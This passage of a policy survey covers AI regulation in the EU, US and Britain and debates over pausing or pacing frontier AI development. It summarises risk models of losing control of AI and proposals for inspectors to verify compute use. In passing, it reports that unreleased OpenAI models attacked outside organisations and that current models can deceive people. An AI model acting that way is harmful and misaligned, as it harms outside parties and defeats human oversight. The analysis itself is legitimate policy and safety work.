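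The delay doesn't affect the duties for general-purpose models, which are the part of the Act most relevant to transformative AI. Tech Jacks Solutions reported after the political agreement in May that these duties would keep their original timetable, with the EU's AI Office enforcing them from August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments also expand the office's enforcement role.

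The EU AI Act lets the AI Office largely decide which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" and so face stricter duties, but the Office can't change the decision to regulate models instead of the companies that make them. Winter and Bullock note that regulating models already causes confusion, because it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one.

### Washington and the states

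In June 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on American states enforcing almost any law on AI. A later version shortened the ban to five years and applied it only to states that accepted certain federal money for broadband. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The ten-year version would have lasted until 2035, well past the date by which Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field.

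Winter and Bullock think it would have been foolish to ban state AI rules without putting federal ones in their place, because Congress passes so few laws that it might have neither passed its own rules nor lifted the ban. The ban could have prevented SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which both became law later that year. Winter and Bullock would prefer a single federal transparency law, and would let Congress override state laws once it had decided on its own rules.

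Supporters of a ban on state AI laws fear fifty conflicting sets of rules. The concern is real, since states set different deadlines for incident reports. But IAPP's *The new frontier* finds that New York amended its law within months to match California's in most respects. So far, the largest states have copied one another's rules for frontier models more than they have contradicted them.

The Trump administration has continued to oppose state regulation. A December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Federal law does not yet contain such a standard. In early November 2026, Trump accepted the idea of guardrails as long as they didn't leave America far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump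 says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). Two weeks later, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

IFP says the government has already intervened to restrict the deployment of Mythos. Without settled rules for such cases, companies can't tell in advance what will lead to a restriction or how to get it lifted.

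Congress may pass some rules in 2027. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would create a federal framework and override state laws on model development for three years. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December. It is better than the 2025 ban in that it would replace the state laws with something and expire much sooner. But if superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, those three years could be the most important, and the bill's value would depend almost entirely on how good the federal rules were.

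### Britain builds capacity without a law

Britain has done more of what Winter and Bullock recommend than the United States has. They estimate that Britain's AISI gets about ten times as much funding as the American CAISI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to secure a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

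A British AI law is further away. A parliamentary committee asked for one in September, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). For now, AISI can show that a model breaks into a well-protected network for $168, but Britain has no dedicated AI law setting out what the developer must then do.

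## Slowing or pausing AI development

If a government tests an AI model and finds it too dangerous to release, it has to decide whether companies should keep building more powerful ones. Many people want companies to slow down or stop, but they disagree about how much, for how long, and what should end the restraint.

### Bans, pauses and pacing

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of MIRI, want the strictest limits on AI development. According to Bostrom, their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide treaty banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better AI algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, because they think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. But Bostrom observes that even they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of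 people genetically engineered for exceptional intelligence.

The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. If scientists can learn whether a superintelligence is safe only by studying one, the ban will keep them from getting the evidence they need to lift it. A supporter could consistently answer that nobody should build it in that case, but the ban would then be permanent in practice.

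A temporary pause ends after a set time, whether or not anyone has shown that AI is safe. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none of the leading companies did.

Pacing means controlling how soon companies develop AI above a stated level of capability, without necessarily stopping them. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing the development of AI that does AI research. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. IFP points out that the letter gives no specific reasons for thinking that companies are close to automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, or that being able to slow it down is a good response. IFP found evidence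 for the first claim, but mostly qualitative arguments for the other two.

Other people oppose any slowdown, usually because of China. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI is a Chinese victory.

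In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants it to go more slowly.

### Four ways to slow companies down

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, proposed four ways for the American government to slow the country's leading AI companies. *How to pace the US frontier* recommends starting with a pause, the simplest of the four, and then moving to rules that would work better but are harder to run. It recommends using either minimum shares or a rule about older models, but not both.

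| Option | What companies must do | What inspectors must be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Use all their computing power to serve outside customers | That no computers are training or improving models |
| Minimum shares | Give, for example, 70% of computing power to customers and 25% to published safety research | How the company uses its computers, whether it trains on customers' data, and the full records of its safety work |
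| Older models | Do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months ago | Whether each use of a newer model counts as AI research |
| Risk limit | Keep the risk of catastrophe below, for example, 1% a month | Nearly everything an employee can see, so that they can judge the danger |

A pause is the easiest option to check, because any large training run would violate it. Companies could still stockpile training data and find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

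Inspectors can enforce a minimum share of computers for safety research by checking that the company has published the results and most of the code. They don't have to decide whether a project is really safety research, which is often a matter of opinion. A company that used those computers to make its models more capable would be paying for discoveries that its rivals could copy for free. However, companies may keep their best methods out of safety research to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a share of about 5% and raise it once inspectors had worked out what companies are allowed to keep secret.

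The rule about older models has a larger effect when progress is faster. At the rate METR measured in November, a nine-month-old model can do tasks less than a fifth as long as the newest model can. At the rate METR found in 2025, the figure would be about 40%. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development could therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect.

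The AI Futures Project thinks a risk limit would be best if assessors could apply it well. A company could meet the limit by working more slowly, but also by watching its models more closely or by using a safer design that needs ten times the computing power. The other rules don't reward these precautions. But a risk limit depends on the assessors' judgment, so companies would press them for low risk estimates, and a hostile government could use high estimates to punish a company it disliked. A rule that every company must use 25% of its computers for safety work is harder to abuse.

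### An example of a risk limit

To show how a risk limit might work, the AI Futures Project considers the period from when AI can do all of a company's programming to when it outdoes the best human experts at virtually every mental task. The group supposes that, at full speed, this period would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance that people permanently lose control. It thinks that with a risk limit, America could cut that chance to about 40% and still stay ahead of China.

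If three companies share the 40% equally over 18 months, each may add roughly 1% a month, compared with about 2.6% at full speed. If slowing down stretched the period to 30 months with the same total, each could add only about 0.6% a month.

These numbers are judgments that the AI Futures Project offers as an example, and it says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of making AI safe. Others give much lower figures. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5% to 10%.

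Even 1% a month is far more risk than governments normally allow. The US aviation regulator limits the chance of each type of catastrophic failure in an aircraft to one in a billion per flight hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times higher per hour, and an AI accident could kill everyone.

### Whether safety research can keep up

Slowing AI development makes AI safer mainly if researchers use the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines how productive safety research must be for a government to promise limits on both danger and delay.

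In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research, and research to make AI more capable. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger from every later AI model by the same proportion. Most of the numbers in Gan's model come from the AI Futures Project's example.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, so it would cause a catastrophe after about 11 days on average. The limit is 0.0492 a month for the three companies together, or about 0.016 each. Researchers therefore have to reduce the final model's hazard by a factor of about 57, which takes 5.8 halvings.

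If the company spent all its computing power on safety, each halving would take about 2.9 months, so reaching the limit would take about 17 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and Gan allows 12 more, the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up if America stopped. That leaves at most 30 months. If *a* is the productivity of safety research compared with Gan's assumption, the government can keep both promises only if:

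17.2 / *a* ≤ 30, so *a* ≥ 0.57

If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, reaching the limit would take at least 34 months, and no way of organising the work could meet the deadline.

Meeting this condition isn't enough, because a company that spent everything on safety would never develop the final model. Gan therefore suggests that the company do only safety research for a year, then follow its original development path a year late. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the company will have four times as much after a year. It will then need only an eighth of its computers, instead of half, to match its original progress, and can use the rest for safety.

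This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that level, it leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% for full speed in the main scenario. Customers get no service until development ends, so they lose all the value of AI services over the first two years and 13% of it over five years. If safety research is between 0.57 and 0.69 times as productive as assumed, Gan doesn't know whether any plan would work.

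With better evidence, customers would lose much less under the promises. A government that could be sure safety research was as productive as Gan assumes could choose a plan with seven and a half months of safety research before development resumes. Customers would then lose only 4.1% of the five-year value, but the risk would again be 8%, compared with 2% under the longer plan at the same productivity.

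Gan's plan lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8% in the model, which is enough to justify the year's delay even if the model greatly overstates the reduction. If losing control of AI meant that everyone died, the delay would save more people now alive than it lost as long as it lowered the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. The model's reduction is 67 points, and even a fiftieth of that, about 1.3 points, would be enough.

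But nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Gan chose the productivity figure to match the AI Futures Project's example, in which a one-year pause reduces the risk to 40%, so we can't use the model to confirm that a pause would work that well. Gan also assumes that lessons from today's models will apply fully to later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as AI improved, safety research would have to be more productive than Gan assumes for the plan to work.

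If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could increase the danger, because people would spend longer with each risky model. In that case, giving most computing power to customers and published safety research would raise the risk by 5 percentage points, and a rule requiring research to use older models would raise it by 17 points.

Companies can also do more safety research without slowing down. In a companion paper, Gan finds that moving computers from serving customers to safety research cuts the risk from 75% to 51% without delaying any new model. Over the 18 months, customers would give up services worth about two months of what they would otherwise have received on average.

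### Pausing once the system exists

Bostrom thinks a pause would be most useful late in development. Before anyone can build AGI, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once AGI exists, they can test it under controlled conditions, alter it, and use it to help with their research.

Bostrom assumes that safety would improve very quickly for the first weeks or months after the system is built, and fast for about another year. Progress would then slow because researchers would have solved the easiest problems. In most of his cases, the best pause between building the system and deploying it lasts from a few months to a few years. Sometimes it is best to hurry through the earlier stages to reach this period of rapid safety progress sooner.

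Suppose the risk is 40%, a year of research on today's systems would cut it by a tenth, and six months of research on the finished system would cut it by half. Slowing down for a year now would remove 4 percentage points of risk. Pausing for six months once the system is finished would remove 20 points and delay the benefits half as long. But if there is only a one-in-five chance that the later pause will happen, planning for it also removes 4 points on average.

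There are good reasons to doubt that companies would pause at that point. They would have spent enormous sums on a system that was ready to sell, and Bostrom notes that the leader is now only a few months ahead of its rivals. The AI Futures Project adds that a government might change its mind, or that AI might pass a more dangerous milestone while people were still arguing about whether it had reached the agreed one.

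Bostrom's plan also relies on keeping the finished system under control while researchers study it. In July 2026, OpenAI models that hadn't been released attacked outside organisations. A more capable model might do far more damage before anyone decides to deploy it.

### Slowing down before then

Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Bostrom, because in Gan's model a powerful AI system is dangerous for as long as it is running. At full speed, development takes 18 months, and three quarters of the danger comes in the last three, when the models are most capable. A one-year pause reduces the risk most if it starts at the beginning of that period, as soon as AI can do all of a company's programming. It then cuts the total risk from 75% to 15%. A pause that starts in about month 17 or later increases the risk, because a very dangerous model keeps running during the pause and there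 is little development left to make safer.

The best time to begin a pause is later if stronger models make safety research much more productive and early lessons go out of date. If productivity triples over the period and half of the early lessons become useless, a pause should begin after about nine months. Even in that case, waiting gains little, because it leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

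Gan's beginning may still be some way off. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that can do all of a company's programming. They are confident that companies should slow down sharply at about that point. Some also think a sharp slowdown today would clearly be good, while others expect it to make little difference or help only slightly. They all want the government to try a mild slowdown now so that inspectors can learn how to enforce one.

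Amodei's argument for slowing down now is similar to Bostrom's argument for waiting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because researchers had nothing useful to do with the time. Studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. Amodei thinks another year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

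Two developments changed Amodei's mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Then OpenAI's models carried out their attacks. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The essay proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some agreements between competitors may be illegal. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance could be checked.

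In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that Amodei would slow AI development far too little. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei would slow to about 50, but Häggström writes, "You need to stop the car!" If nobody knows where the edge is, slowing down may only delay reaching it.

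The comparison is persuasive if the driver can't see any better at 50 km/h. Amodei argues that researchers with more time would recognize the danger before they reached it. Whether they would depends on how productive safety research is, and nobody has an estimate of that productivity, which Gan's model requires as an input.

In November, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on making future models more capable. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). Häggström now says he should have written 85 km/h instead of 50. If AI reaches the critical level after six more generations of Claude, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the 14-day waits would add at most 84 days.

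Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for each generation of models. Over six generations, the waits would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two he hopes to gain. The real delay would be shorter, because companies could keep doing research with their older models while they waited.

### If rivals don't slow down

A company that slows down by itself may lose its lead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that does all their programming to AI that outdoes the best experts. If a rule made all three devote the same share of their computing power to research, at the level best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall from 75% to about 4%.

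The companies race partly because each considers only its own share of the danger it creates, but in the main scenario the contest for the prize matters more. Removing only that contest would close over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, or 69% if full speed carried a 25% risk instead of 75%.

When one company adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow down only partway, so the risk falls much less than it would under a common rule. This is a reason to doubt that Anthropic's 14 days will change the industry by example. Amodei is more optimistic, and reports that other companies often copy Anthropic's safety practices after losing recruits to it. A company may well publish a safety report to avoid losing recruits, but giving up its commercial lead would be a far greater sacrifice.

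On 29 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five leading AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan expects the companies to keep racing as before, because each still gains just as much by going faster.

Companies that agree to limit the pace of AI development will also want a say in where the limit is set. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed Amodei's September proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei, its CEO, called for a slower pace. A limit that kept every company in its current place would favor the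 leader, which is a reason for someone outside the industry to set the limit, though not a reason to reject the idea.

### If China doesn't slow down

The AI Futures Project estimates that American models are four to eight months ahead of Chinese models in capability. But Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the output of American models and using American discoveries, so the group thinks China would need about a year to catch up if America stopped. America could therefore slow down for a while and speed up again if China was about to overtake it. China might also choose to slow down for its own safety.

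The risk of theft strengthens the case for slowing down. American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign spies, so if one rushed to build a superhuman system, China might soon have a copy. If companies improved their security while they slowed down, America could end up with a longer lead.

These replies support a short slowdown, but not a long one. The estimate of a year is another judgment, and a company two months from losing its lead may not be reassured by it. An American slowdown also does not improve safety if companies only wait out the year.

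The AI Futures Project thinks an agreement with China could gain years, perhaps decades. Bostrom suggests a modest version. If both countries were close to building dangerous systems and neither had a clear lead, they might both suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest computing centres were idle.

Longer and stricter agreements bring other dangers. A country might cheat in secret, or accuse another of cheating and start a conflict. An exemption for national security would push AI development into military programmes, with less public oversight and perhaps less skill at making AI safe. Rules strict enough to prevent all this might require so much surveillance and control that the world became less free. A worldwide ban would face all these problems for as long as it lasted.

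### Computing power that builds up

Companies may keep buying chips and improving algorithms during a pause, so progress could be explosive when it ends. The AI Futures Project compares the unused computing power to dry tinder. Bostrom adds that people would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems.

If computing power doubles every six months, a company has four times as much after a one-year pause. In Gan's model, that lets it do research about twice as fast. The faster pace can make a pause safer, because the company spends less time with each dangerous model on the way to the final one. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a one-year pause at the beginning would cut the risk by almost five percentage points. A pause that began after about month 13 would increase the risk.

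That result assumes that moving from one model to a stronger one is equally dangerous at any speed. If people make more mistakes when they hurry, the sudden burst of progress could cancel the benefit. A company going twice as fast would probably check its work less carefully.

Making companies use their chips to serve customers avoids waste, but they could move those chips to training as soon as the rule ended. A government could lift the limit in stages rather than all at once. For an international agreement, the AI Futures Project has proposed a drastic safeguard called "mutually assured compute destruction", which it thinks a domestic slowdown needs less.

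### Calling for a slowdown too early

A slowdown that comes too early may use up the political support for a later one. If companies paused for a year with no apparent result, Bostrom expects that people would call the pause pointless and be less willing to repeat it. If nobody listened to the warnings and no disaster followed, the people who gave them would lose credibility. A campaign for a pause could also make the subject so partisan that governments could no longer pass careful safety rules.

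The one recent example is mildly encouraging. Companies ignored the 2023 call for a pause, and the catastrophe that some of its supporters feared hasn't happened. Yet by August 2026, IFP could list Altman, Amodei, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Demis Hassabis among those who had suggested they would support managing the pace of AI. The 2023 call didn't make the idea unacceptable, though support might have grown faster without it. If governments had imposed an expensive slowdown, it might have caused more resentment.

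Waiting to act also has political dangers. IFP expects that if automated research begins to do serious harm, the public will demand action, and unprepared politicians may respond with crude measures, such as a proposed ban on AI data centres. The ban would slow dangerous research but also take computing power away from everything else. The AI Futures Project argues that starting early sets a precedent and gives inspectors practice. A pilot in which companies devoted 5% of their computing power to published safety research would set some precedent and give inspectors some practice, and there would be little to resent if the danger turned out to be distant.

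### What people would give up

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and says that his father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later. Slowing AI development will probably mean that some people die of diseases that faster development would have cured in time. Bostrom also warns that a short moratorium could become permanent, because each new group of leaders could find its own reasons to extend it.

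IFP's version of pacing is an if-then rule for moving computing power and staff away from the riskiest automated research, meant to keep as many of the benefits as possible. Some of these resources would go to serving customers and building specialised tools such as AlphaFold, and the rest to making models safer or helping society withstand attacks. IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster than it does today, as long as a jump like the one to Mythos Preview didn't come every day.

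This would work well for benefits that existing models can provide. Many hospitals and small businesses have barely begun to use current AI, and more computing power would make it cheaper for them. It would do less for a patient whose cure depends on a much more capable model. The best AI researchers may also be poor at building hospital software, and the computers may not suit the new work either. In a filing quoted by Gan, Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" but warns that some of its infrastructure might be poorly suited to new needs.

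The loss also depends on which research slows down. A limit on using AI to build more capable AI would still let drug researchers use every model already on sale, while a ban on data centres would slow their work immediately.
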